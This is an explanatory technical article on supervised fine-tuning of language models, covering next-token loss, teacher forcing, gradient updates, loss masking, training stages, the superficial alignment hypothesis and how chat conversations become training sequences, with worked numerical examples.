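# Supervised fine-tuning of language models with next-token prediction: instructions, dialogue, reasoning traces, tool calls and code infilling

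## How next-token prediction works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the further training of a language model on example responses so that it produces similar ones. It follows pre-training, the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of a broad body of text. Developers use SFT to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions, holds a conversation, works through a problem in writing or calls other programs. For example, a base model, which has only been pre-trained, may continue the question "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals, while a fine-tuned model answers it (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

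Both stages use almost the same loss, which is the number that training minimizes. Most practical choices in fine-tuning are about what goes into the loss.

### From text to probabilities

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary of, say, 32,000 entries. Common words usually have their own token, and a rare word takes several. A few special tokens stand for events instead of text, such as the start of a document or the end of the model's turn.

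Given some tokens, the model computes one number for every entry in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. They can be negative, and they add up to nothing in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Only differences between logits matter, since adding 5 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because the probabilities sum to one, raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others.

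A model that gives probabilities for the next token gives a probability for any whole text as well, by the chain rule:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

This equation holds exactly for every distribution over texts, so predicting one token at a time does not in principle limit what a model can express, as Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. To generate text, a program samples a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the input and repeats until it samples the end token.

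### The loss, with an example

Training requires a measure of how badly the model predicted each token. The standard measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The NLL is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.61 for 0.01. The logarithm turns the product above into a sum, so the NLL of a text is the sum of the NLLs of its tokens. When each position has one correct token, the NLL is also called cross-entropy loss.

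In this example, the prompt is "Name Peru's capital" and the response is "Lima." We assume that the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, produces four tokens for the prompt and three for the response, including the end token. A start token precedes the prompt so that "Name" also has a token before it. The example's probabilities are invented.

| Correct token | Part | Probability | NLL |
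|---|---|---|---|
| Name | prompt | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Peru | prompt | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 's | prompt | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| capital | prompt | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Lima | response | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| . | response | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| end token | response | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| **Total** | | | **8.85** |

Multiplying the seven probabilities gives 0.000144, the chance that the model would write exactly this text from scratch. The negative logarithm of 0.000144 is again 8.85. Dividing that by the seven tokens gives a mean loss of 1.26.

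Perplexity is the exponential of that mean, here about 3.5. Roughly, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among three or four equally likely tokens at every step. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the mean NLL. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the computation as looking up the probability of each correct token, taking the negative logarithm, and averaging.

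The loss on real text cannot reach zero, because real text is not fully predictable. If half the people answering a question begin with "Lima" and half with "The", the best possible prediction gives each a probability of 0.5, and the loss at that position is still 0.69. A model that gave "Lima" 0.99 would have a lower loss on half the examples but a much higher loss on the other half, so its average loss would rise. Minimising NLL therefore pushes a model towards the frequencies in its training data.

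Perplexity has recently become a public measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on text held out from training and proposed using it to compare developers. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models, all measured on code from OpenAI's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the second rate, the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct token grows by about 17 percent a year.

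Comparisons across model families are harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that different tokenizers and datasets give different scores. If another tokenizer cut the Peru example into five tokens and the model gave the whole text the same probability, the total would still be 8.85, but the mean per token would be 1.77 instead of 1.26. Similarly, the loss curves of two fine-tuning runs are comparable only if the tokenizer, the data and the tokens counted in the loss are all the same.

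### Teacher forcing

In teacher forcing, the model's input during training always contains the correct preceding tokens, not the model's own predictions. The model in the example gave "Lima" a probability of 0.40 and may well have given "The" a higher one. The input at the next position still contains "Lima", so the 0.80 for the full stop is its probability after "Lima". Bachmann and Nagarajan credit teacher forcing to Williams and Zipser in 1989.

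Teacher forcing also makes training fast, because the correct text is known in advance and the model can process all of it in one pass. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes this as the implicit standard for transformers, the network design behind most current language models. A causal mask prevents each position from using later tokens, so each prediction depends only on the tokens before it. The target at each position is the next token in the text. In the example, the input is the start token and the first six tokens, and the targets are the seven tokens in the table, so one pass gives seven predictions and seven losses.

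During generation, there is no correct text to supply, so the model must read its own output, and an early mistake becomes part of the input for everything after it. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a different problem can arise during training. Their test task is a graph in which several separate paths lead out from one start point, and the model must write the path that ends at a given goal. An easy way to find this path is to trace it backwards from the goal. But under teacher forcing, the input already contains the correct path so far, so the model can predict most of the later points by finding the last point in the list of connections and copying its neighbour. That shortcut fits nearly every token but fails at the first step, where the model must choose among the paths. The transformer and the Mamba model they trained both failed on new graphs of the same kind as those in training.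 Training the model to predict several future tokens without seeing the earlier ones among them solved the task in some settings.

The graph task is artificial, and the result does not show that ordinary fine-tuning data has the same defect, but it shows why a low average loss can mislead. If the correct prefix makes most of an answer's tokens easy to predict, a high loss on the few that require a decision has little effect on the average.

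### What one update does

Training changes the model by following the gradient, which records how much the loss would change if each number in the model moved a little. For NLL and softmax, the gradient on the logits has a very simple form. Let $y$ be the correct token. Its loss is

$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Differentiate with respect to any logit $z_i$. The second term gives $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just $p_i$. The first term gives $-1$ if $i$ is the correct token and nothing otherwise. So

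$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = p_i \quad \text{for } i \neq y.$$

An update moves against the gradient, raising the logit of the correct token in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave it. The update also lowers the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's own probability, so the increases and decreases sum to zero.

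Suppose a training example continues "Name Peru's capital" with "Lima", and the model, which has a three-token vocabulary, assigns probabilities of 0.40 to "Lima", 0.35 to "The" and 0.25 to the third token. The gradients of the loss with respect to the logits are −0.60, 0.35 and 0.25. If one could subtract them directly from the logits, "Lima" would rise to 0.62, "The" would fall to 0.21 and the third token would fall to 0.17. "The" could have begun a good answer, but the loss favours only the token in the example, and the most probable alternative is lowered the most.

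The size of the push depends only on the probability of the correct token. "Peru", with a probability of 0.05, gets a push of 0.95, and the end token, with a probability of 0.90, gets a push of 0.10. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a drawback of this in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*. A token may have a low probability because the model has yet to learn it or because the data contains a mistake, and NLL pushes equally hard in both cases. Other loss functions multiply the push by a factor that depends on the model's confidence, while for NLL this factor is always one.

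Training changes the logits indirectly, by changing the weights. Backpropagation uses these numbers to compute gradients for the weights, working back through the network layer by layer, and an optimiser then changes the weights by a small amount. Because the same weights produce every other prediction, an update that makes "Lima" more likely here will also shift the model's output on prompts that look nothing like this one. These wider shifts cause both the useful generalisation and the damage from fine-tuning.

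### Which tokens count, and which tokens the model can see

So far all seven tokens have counted equally. A loss mask changes that. It is a list of ones and zeros, one for each target token, and the loss becomes

$$L = \frac{\sum_t m_t\, \ell_t}{\sum_t m_t},$$

where $\ell_t$ is the NLL of token $t$ and $m_t$ is its entry in the mask. With seven ones this gives the 1.26 from before. A zero removes a token from the sum above the line and from the count below it. The common practice, which Lambert describes, is to put zeros over the prompt, so that the model does not learn to predict users' questions.

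Software often stores the mask inside the targets. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a tool for fine-tuning language models, leaves a position out of the loss when its target is −100 instead of a token's number.

The loss mask is easy to confuse with the attention mask. Attention lets one position in a transformer draw on information from others, and the attention mask controls which positions are available to it. In code, "attention mask" usually means a list that separates real tokens from padding, the filler that brings short examples in a batch up to the length of the longest. Padding should have a zero in both masks. A masked prompt token has a zero in the loss mask and a one in the attention mask, so the model uses it as context but isn't trained to predict it.

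Gradients still pass through a token that is masked from the loss. The network computes an internal vector for "Peru", and attention feeds that vector into the position that predicts "Lima". The loss on "Lima" therefore depends on the vector, and backpropagation adjusts the weights that produced it. Masking "Peru" from the loss only means that the model isn't trained to predict "Peru" after "Name". Putting the zero in the attention mask by mistake would be far worse, because the model would learn to answer "Lima" to a question with the country missing.

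The one-place shift between inputs and targets also causes mistakes. The model predicts "Lima", the first token of the response, at the position of "capital", the last token of the prompt. The mask must therefore depend on whether each position's target belongs to the prompt. Masking every position whose *input* belongs to the prompt removes "Lima" from the loss, so the model trains on every response token except the first.

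### The order of training

Pre-training comes first and has historically taken most of the computing. For DeepSeek R1, the model that made reasoning training widely known, Lambert gives 2.8 million GPU hours for pre-training the underlying model and 147,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. Reinforcement learning's share has grown since, and so has the number of stages after pre-training. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe had one round of SFT on about 10,000 examples, then trained a model of human preferences, then used reinforcement learning. DeepSeek R1 went through SFT, reinforcement learning, a second round of SFT on about 800,000 examples and more reinforcement learning. Several recipes from 2026 start with general SFT, train separate specialists with more SFT and reinforcement learning, and then combine the specialists' skills by training one final model to learn from all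 of them.

SFT applies the masked loss above to example responses. These can come from people, a stronger model, or an earlier version of the same model whose outputs the developers filtered. The training signal is dense because every response token has a target, but narrow because the model sees only one way to respond, with no information about how good that response is or which other responses would be bad.

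Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on responses it has written itself. The model makes several attempts at a task, and each attempt receives a reward. The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. The update then makes the tokens of high-reward attempts more likely and, in most methods, those of low-reward attempts less likely. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) notes that the NLL loss lowers the probability of alternative tokens only because probabilities must sum to one, while RL often penalises a bad choice directly. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists solving science problems, writing code and behaving as a helpful and honest assistant among the things that models learn at this stage. Developers measure pre-training loss on the base model,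 so it doesn't reflect any of this learning.

To judge models after SFT or RL, researchers usually count solved tasks, and a common measure is pass@k: the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $c$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - c)^k.$$

With $c = 0.2$, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@10 is 0.89. Scores on a set of tasks are averages, and the choice of $k$ can change which model looks better. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 0.5 at every $k$. A model that solves each task half the time also scores 0.5 on pass@1, but more than 0.99 on pass@10. Fine-tuning that turned the second model into the first would not change pass@1, even though the model could no longer solve half of the tasks.

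## What fine-tuning changes in a pre-trained model

Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and keeps the same network and loss formula. The data change, the updates become smaller, and fewer of the tokens count toward the loss. Two model reports from 2026 give enough detail to compare the stages. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter coding model from the software company JetBrains. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a general model ten times that size. The learning rate in the table sets how far each update moves the weights.

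| | Mellum 2, pre-training | Mellum 2, SFT | Nemotron 3 Super, pre-training | Nemotron 3 Super, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data | Web text, code, mathematics | Conversations, coding tasks, tool use | Web text, code, mathematics | Conversations, coding tasks, tool use |
| Amount | 10.65 trillion tokens | 47 or 167 billion tokens | 25 trillion tokens | Over 7 million examples |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.00003 | 0.00045 | 0.00001 |
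| Tokens per update | 33.6 million | 8.4 million | 25.2 million | About 17 million |
| Tokens in the loss | All | The model's turns | All | The model's turns |

JetBrains trained two versions of Mellum 2. SFT used 47 billion tokens for the Instruct version, which answers directly, and 167 billion for the Thinking version, which writes a reasoning trace first. For the Thinking version, the loss covered only the last turn of each example. Both totals count masked tokens and three passes over the data, yet they are only 0.4 and 1.6 percent of the pre-training total. Kojic and colleagues also repeated data in pre-training. They went through their raw code three times and used no dataset more than four times because further repeats brought no gain.

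The Instruct run made about 5,600 updates, compared with 323,000 in pre-training. The sum of the learning rates over all updates, a crude measure of how far training can move the weights, was roughly 1,000 times smaller than in pre-training. Both developers lowered the learning rate as pre-training ended, JetBrains to zero and NVIDIA to 0.0000045, so SFT begins by raising it again.

### The whole text and the response alone

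The last row of the table marks the main mathematical difference between the stages. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response, the chain rule gives

$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(x) + \log p(y \mid x).$$

Pre-training fits the left-hand side, the joint probability of the whole text, without distinguishing the prompt from the response. Standard SFT fits only the last term, the conditional probability of the response given the prompt. In the Peru example, the total NLL of 8.85 splits into 7.60 for the four prompt tokens and 1.25 for the three response tokens, so most of the pre-training loss on that text comes from predicting the question. SFT drops the 7.60, and its loss then does nothing to preserve the model's predictions of prompts. A later section reports experiments on whether to keep some weight on the prompt.

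A base model has a conditional distribution as well, since it can continue any prompt. That distribution reflects the documents in which such a prompt occurs. On the web, "Explain gravity" might be a line in an exam paper, an item in a list of essay topics or the title of an encyclopaedia entry for children. In an exam paper the next words could well be "(4 marks)", followed by another question. A base model that writes "(4 marks)" has made a good prediction and given a useless answer. If $d$ stands for the kind of document, the prediction is an average over kinds:

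$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_d p(d \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, d).$$

Suppose the model assigns a combined probability of 0.7 to exam papers and topic lists, and 0.3 to texts that go on to explain gravity. It will then answer about three times in ten. Fine-tuning could make it answer nearly every time by raising the 0.3 close to 1, without teaching it any physics. A transformer holds no explicit list of document kinds, so the formula is only a way of thinking about its predictions, but it shows how a little training could change a model's behaviour so much.

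### What the loss does with narrow data

Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the distribution of responses in the fine-tuning data and $p(y \mid x)$ the model's. For a given prompt, the average NLL over the data is

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log p(y \mid x) = H(q) + \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}.$$

The first term on the right, $H(q)$, is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Minimising NLL therefore minimises this divergence. Researchers call it the forward KL because it averages over the data, while the reverse KL averages over the model's outputs.

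Forward KL rises sharply when a model gives a low probability to anything in the data, including mistakes. Suppose 10 percent of the example answers to some question are wrong. A model that copies those proportions has an average loss of 0.33. A better model, which gives the wrong answer a probability of only 0.01, has a loss of 0.47. Training on this dataset would push the better model towards being wrong one time in ten.

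Narrow data cause the opposite problem. If every explanation in the dataset is a cheerful paragraph of 100 words, then $q$ is zero for equations, diagrams and long answers, and a model achieves the lowest loss by never writing them. If each prompt has only one response, the loss is lowest when the model gives that response with probability one. Real runs stop well short of this because they make few passes over the data at a low learning rate, and the same weights also have to fit thousands of other prompts.

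### Does fine-tuning teach, or only select?

Developers first used SFT on a large scale to make models follow written instructions. In 2021, Wei and colleagues at Google rewrote more than 60 existing language datasets as instructions and fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on them to create FLAN. On kinds of task left out of its training, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples. FLAN's tasks were academic ones, such as translation and judging whether one sentence implies another. For InstructGPT, in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used requests that people had sent to the company's models. They paid contractors to write good responses, fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, and then applied reinforcement learning. People preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-size GPT-3, which was more than 100 times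 larger.

In both projects, a little training had a large effect, which raised the question of what the training added. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues created LIMA by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human judges rated its responses as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 percent of comparisons. The team proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with people.

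In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), Hewitt and colleagues trained base models on responses without the instructions. The models therefore learned $p(y)$ and never saw an instruction $x$ paired with its response $y$. They still followed instructions, though less well than models trained on both. Fine-tuning on a single kind of task, such as writing poems, also produced models that could write a recipe on request. The team also got a base model to follow instructions without any training by adjusting its probabilities with three handwritten rules: make the end of the text gradually more likely, penalise repetition, and change the probabilities of 15 words. These results imply that base models already connect instructions with suitable responses.

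These experiments show that a base model can follow instructions after a small change, but not that more fine-tuning would add nothing. Most of the criticism has concerned the second claim. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model close to its best score, and found that scores on many tasks kept rising with more training. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that retraining only a model's output layer was not enough for reasoning tasks. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also suggests that reasoning may be less superficial than style.

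Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that the two sides were using different definitions, and offer one that can be measured. They call their measure task complexity. It is the size of the smallest program that scores at least $\delta$ on a task $T$, where the program can use the model's weights $\theta$ without counting them towards its own length:

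$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}.$$

Under this hypothesis, many tasks that would need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the team built the shortest programs they could find, and the lengths they report are upper bounds. Some programs contain a compressed prompt, others contain compressed training examples on which they fine-tune the model, and others contain a small set of extra weights. The compression uses the model's predictions, so a text takes about as many bits as its NLL divided by the natural logarithm of 2. The Peru text would take about 13 bits.

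None of the three base models tested solved more than 29.6 percent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems on its own. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2 percent. A program of about 150 kilobytes brought it to 78.4 percent, and much longer programs added little. These results support the hypothesis at moderate levels of performance. They are also compatible with the critics' results, because the last few points may need far more information than the first fifty.

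The same team compared models before and after post-training, which for these models includes more than SFT. The base version of Olmo3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score in mathematics. After post-training, using more than 10,000 bits hardly changed the score. This fits the idea that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. But the best score the team could get from a smaller model, SmolLM3, also rose from 58.4 to 82.8 percent, which a change of format alone would not obviously cause. Post-training for both models included training data for this test, which may explain part of the effect.

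The hypothesis is best supported for format, style and the tendency to answer at all. It is weaker for difficult reasoning and barely covers new facts. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites studies in which using fine-tuning to force new knowledge into a model made it hallucinate more. Someone with 1,000 good examples can reasonably expect to change how a model responds, but should be much less confident of changing what it knows.

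### Instruction data before fine-tuning

Many base models are now pre-trained on SFT data as well as ordinary text, although the argument so far has assumed ordinary text alone. Kojic and colleagues added SFT data to pre-training after the first 58 percent of the tokens, and used examples of coding agents at work in a later stage that trained the model to handle long inputs. NVIDIA includes synthetic SFT-style data, including reasoning data, in its pre-training mixture. Base models of this kind may well answer "Explain gravity" without any fine-tuning, so an experiment that fine-tunes one on a handful of examples also measures the effect of the earlier instruction data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reduced this problem in most of their experiments by using checkpoints from the end of the first pre-training stage.

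Developers now commonly add a phase between pre-training and fine-tuning, called mid-training, in which they mix specialised data into the general text. Some include such data from the start of pre-training. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Front-Loading Reasoning* with 8-billion-parameter models, each trained from scratch on one trillion tokens. They pre-trained one model without reasoning data. For the others, a fifth of the tokens came from problems with worked answers, taken from a large and varied collection, a small collection of long reasoning traces from strong models, or both. Every model then went through SFT on the small collection.

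| Reasoning data in pre-training | Average score after SFT |
|---|---|
| None | 29.9 |
| None, with twice the SFT data | 34.0 |
| Small collection | 37.3 |
| Large collection | 46.7 |
| Both | 51.0 |

The paper also gives 26.6 for the first row, apparently an average over several SFT datasets, but the order is the same with either figure. The gap remained after reinforcement learning, when the model with no early reasoning data scored 37.9 on a similar group of tests and the model with both collections scored 56.7.

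Akter and colleagues conclude that SFT cannot make up for a weak foundation. Their experiment does not quite establish this, because the models given reasoning data early also saw more of it. Their pre-training included 200 billion tokens of reasoning data. Doubling the SFT data added 4.8 million examples, which would come to less than 160 billion tokens even if every example had filled the model's 32,000-token window. The experiment does show that SFT at the scale tested could not replace a very large amount of reasoning data in pre-training, but it leaves open whether the timing itself mattered.

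*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of timing separately from the amount of data, using a much smaller model of 135 million parameters and a collection of texts about music. Each model saw every music text exactly once, either mixed into pre-training or in a dedicated stage afterwards. Saving all the texts for the later stage gave the lowest loss on music immediately after that stage. Moving some of them into pre-training raised this loss, but left the model with a lower loss on music after further fine-tuning on chemistry. This experiment therefore favours keeping scarce data for the end if a developer will release the model straight after SFT.

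Developers can also use the same data in both pre-training and fine-tuning. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), researchers at DatologyAI mixed 300 million tokens of specialised text into the pre-training of a 1-billion-parameter model, repeating the text up to 33 times, and then fine-tuned the model on the same text. Compared with fine-tuning alone, this lowered the final loss by 0.8 percent for chemistry, 1.5 percent for mathematical proofs and 2.0 percent for music. For proofs, the gain was enough to put the model ahead of one with three times as many parameters that was trained on the proofs only in fine-tuning. The researchers attribute the benefit to less overfitting, because mixing the specialised text with general text let the model train on it many times before starting to memorise it.

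Not every kind of fine-tuning data necessarily belongs in an earlier stage. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on web text, added one kind of specialised data partway through, and then fine-tuned them. At the largest size, adding code lowered the loss on a Python dataset after SFT from 2.174 to 1.888. Adding FLAN's instructions changed the loss by at most 0.002 on any of four fine-tuning datasets, including LIMA's. The gains were largest where the added data was closer to the fine-tuning set in token frequencies than web text was. Loss on reference answers is a poor measure of whether a model answers at all, so the instruction data may have changed behaviour in ways this experiment could not detect.

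Liu and colleagues also compared mixing with a complete switch to specialised data. For a 160-million-parameter model, a mixture with 20 percent code gave a loss of 2.134 on the Python dataset after SFT. A late switch to pure code gave 2.219, even though it exposed the model to about twice as many code tokens. The mixture had started much earlier, so the comparison does not isolate the value of keeping general text. When they varied both the start and the proportion, 80 percent code worked best when it began early and did worse than 10 percent when it began near the end.

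## Writing conversations as training sequences

Datasets usually store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some text. A model reads a single sequence of tokens, so anyone preparing an SFT run has to turn the list into a sequence and decide which tokens count in the loss. Software automates most of this, but with its default settings it can include the wrong tokens in the loss.

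### From messages to labels

Each message in a conversation has a role, usually system, user or assistant. The system message comes first and holds context and instructions for the whole conversation, such as the date or a writing style. User messages come from the person, and assistant messages come from the model. A chat template is a short program that joins the messages into one text and adds special tokens to mark where each begins and ends.

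*Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook *The RLHF Book*, gives a template derived from ChatML, an early OpenAI format. The sequence begins with a single start token. Each message then consists of a marker that opens the turn, the role name, a line break, the text, an end-of-turn token and another line break. Other model families use different markers, and some end the assistant's turn with the same token that ends a document.

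In the example below, the system message contains an instruction to be brief, and the user asks for the capital of Peru and then the capital of Chile. With a tokenizer like the one assumed earlier, the conversation is 41 tokens long. A 1 in the last column means the tokens in that row count in the loss.

| Tokens, in order | Number | Loss mask |
|---|---|---|
| start token | 1 | 0 |
| opening marker, "system", line break | 3 | 0 |
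| Be / brief / . | 3 | 0 |
| end-of-turn token, line break | 2 | 0 |
| opening marker, "user", line break | 3 | 0 |
| Name / Peru / 's / capital | 4 | 0 |
| end-of-turn token, line break | 2 | 0 |
| opening marker, "assistant", line break | 3 | 0 |
| Lima / . / end-of-turn token | 3 | 1 |
| line break | 1 | 0 |
| opening marker, "user", line break | 3 | 0 |
| And / Chile / 's / ? | 4 | 0 |
| end-of-turn token, line break | 2 | 0 |
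| opening marker, "assistant", line break | 3 | 0 |
| Santiago / . / end-of-turn token | 3 | 1 |
| line break | 1 | 0 |

Only six of the 41 tokens count, so the labels, which are the stored targets, hold −100 at the other 35 positions.

The loss doesn't need to include the three tokens that open the assistant's turn (the marker, the role name and the line break), because the model never has to produce them. In use, a program adds them after the user's message, and the model continues from there. Including them would do little harm, but it would make the mean loss misleadingly low. They follow every user message, so the model soon predicts them almost perfectly. With the probabilities from the first section, the mean loss on "Lima", the full stop and the end token is 0.42. Adding three tokens with a loss near zero would halve it to about 0.21.

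The loss has to include the end-of-turn token, because generation stops only when the model produces it. If the mask excludes the token, fine-tuning doesn't train the model to produce it after a finished answer. A base model may hardly have seen the token before, so it will probably keep writing after "Lima.", perhaps adding an invented user question, until it reaches the length limit. A model that already had chat training may keep stopping correctly, which can hide the mistake. The RLHF Book suggests watching this behaviour develop by fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter base model and printing its answers every 50 updates. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and writes malformed role markers. After a few hundred updates it gives short answers and stops.

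### Training on every answer at once

Let $s$ be the system message, $u_i$ the user's $i$-th message and $a_i$ the assistant's $i$-th answer, including its end token. The loss on a conversation with $N$ answers, before averaging, is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(a_i \mid s, u_1, a_1, \dots, u_i).$$

One pass computes the whole sum. The causal mask lets the prediction of "Lima" depend only on the 21 tokens before it, so the later question about Chile does not affect it. The prediction of "Santiago" depends on the 37 tokens before it, including the first answer as it appears in the data. Goru, Mehta and Jain (2025), in *Efficient Single-Pass Training for Multi-Turn Reasoning*, point out that a separate pass for each answer would give the same total loss but require more computation. In this example, the two passes would process 66 tokens (25 + 41) instead of 41.

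The other common choice is to count only the last answer in the loss. In the example, the model would then not be trained to produce "Lima." Developers can include it by unfolding the conversation into two examples, one that ends after "Lima." and one that ends after "Santiago." If each answer has the same history as before, unfolding only repeats computation. It is useful when the earlier answers are bad targets, or when the history should look different for each answer.

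Earlier answers can be bad targets because they contain mistakes. If the user's second message corrects the first answer, computing the loss on every answer trains the model to make the mistake as well as to fix it. *ReSURE* (2025) describes the more general problem that the quality of reference answers varies with their depth in the conversation. Early turns tend to be short and easy to match. The method keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the loss at each depth and uses them to weight each example.

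There is little direct evidence on the choice of mask. In *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?*, Occhipinti, Nissim and Guerini (2026) compared a loss on the final turn with a loss on all tokens. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on film dialogues to speak as a character, with short biographies of both speakers in the prompt. They then gave each generated dialogue to a second model and asked it which of three biographies was the character's. To detect copying, they also counted the dialogues in which a speaker used a rare word from a biography.

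| | Loss on all tokens | Loss on final turn |
|---|---|---|
| Character identified, other speaker visible | 84.0% | 83.1% |
| Character identified, other speaker hidden | 71.2% | 67.2% |
| Character's lines copy own biography | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Character's lines copy other speaker's biography | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Other speaker's lines copy character's biography | 2.6% | 1.9% |

Occhipinti and colleagues chose the final-turn loss because it reduced several kinds of copying, but the differences are small. In the third row, the counts are 129 and 116 dialogues out of 4,375. Without fine-tuning the count was 1,850, so fine-tuning with either loss removed nearly all the copying. The loss on all tokens also covered the biographies and the other speaker's lines, so the experiment can't show whether it is better to compute the loss on every assistant turn or only the last.

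There is better evidence on whether to include longer conversations at all. *TurnWise* (2026), which compares models' abilities in single exchanges and in longer conversations, added synthetic conversations to an SFT dataset and cut them to different lengths. On one multi-turn test, the score rose from 10.0 to 16.9 when the added conversations had one user message each, and to 20.7 when they had up to two. Allowing up to eight did not raise it further. The added conversations also lowered the score on a test of following precise instructions from 81.3 to between 72.8 and 76.3. Further training on preferences between responses largely removed that drop, but it also removed most of the multi-turn gain. The multi-turn score was then 37.4 without the added conversations and at most 39.3 with them.

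### When the template deletes earlier reasoning

JetBrains used both masks for Mellum 2. For the Instruct version, Kojic and colleagues computed the loss on every assistant turn and discarded any reasoning in the data. For the Thinking version, they computed the loss only on the last assistant turn and its reasoning trace. They excluded conversations without a trace and expanded each of the rest into up to five examples. The conversation history repeated across these examples probably helps explain why the Thinking version needed over three times as many SFT tokens, though the traces also add tokens. The two versions also differ in their templates and data, so comparing their scores would not show which mask is better.

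The Thinking version needs a different mask because many templates delete old reasoning. Suppose the assistant writes a trace before answering "Lima." When the user then asks about Chile, the template removes the trace to save space and keeps only the answer. The model therefore generates "Lima." directly after the trace, but in the later history "Lima." directly follows the question it answers.

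An ordinary training sequence can match only one of these. If it keeps the first trace, the model learns to answer the second question with that trace in view, although the trace will be missing in use. If the template deletes the first trace before training and "Lima." still counts toward the loss, the model learns to answer the first question without reasoning. Unfolding solves both problems because each example has only one trace, just before the answer that counts, and the same history the model will have in use.

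Goru and colleagues propose doing this in one pass by including two copies of each answer in the sequence. The loss includes the first copy, which can attend to the trace. The second copy is excluded from the loss and can't attend to the trace, and all later messages attend only to this copy. The method also renumbers token positions as if the second copy directly followed the user's question.

They calculate that attention computation grows with $N^2$ for the single pass and with $N^3$ for separate passes, where $N$ is the number of exchanges. In short conversations, the single pass saves less than these growth rates suggest. If questions, traces and answers all have length $\ell$, separate passes process $(N^2 + 2N)\ell$ tokens and the single pass processes $4N\ell$. For five exchanges, that is $35\ell$ against $20\ell$. If the traces are ten times as long as the rest, the totals rise to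 $80\ell$ and $65\ell$, but the difference stays at $15\ell$ because both methods process every trace once. The single pass also requires a custom attention mask, which complicates the training code.

A developer could instead keep old reasoning traces in the history, both in training and in use. Whether this helps seems to depend on the task. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping them improved reasoning models' results by about 2 to 5 percent on a multi-turn tool-calling test. For conversation, *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) kept earlier reasoning for Qwen3.8-Flash in four settings and found lower average scores in three of them. Both experiments changed what the model could read in use, so neither measures the effect of training on such histories.

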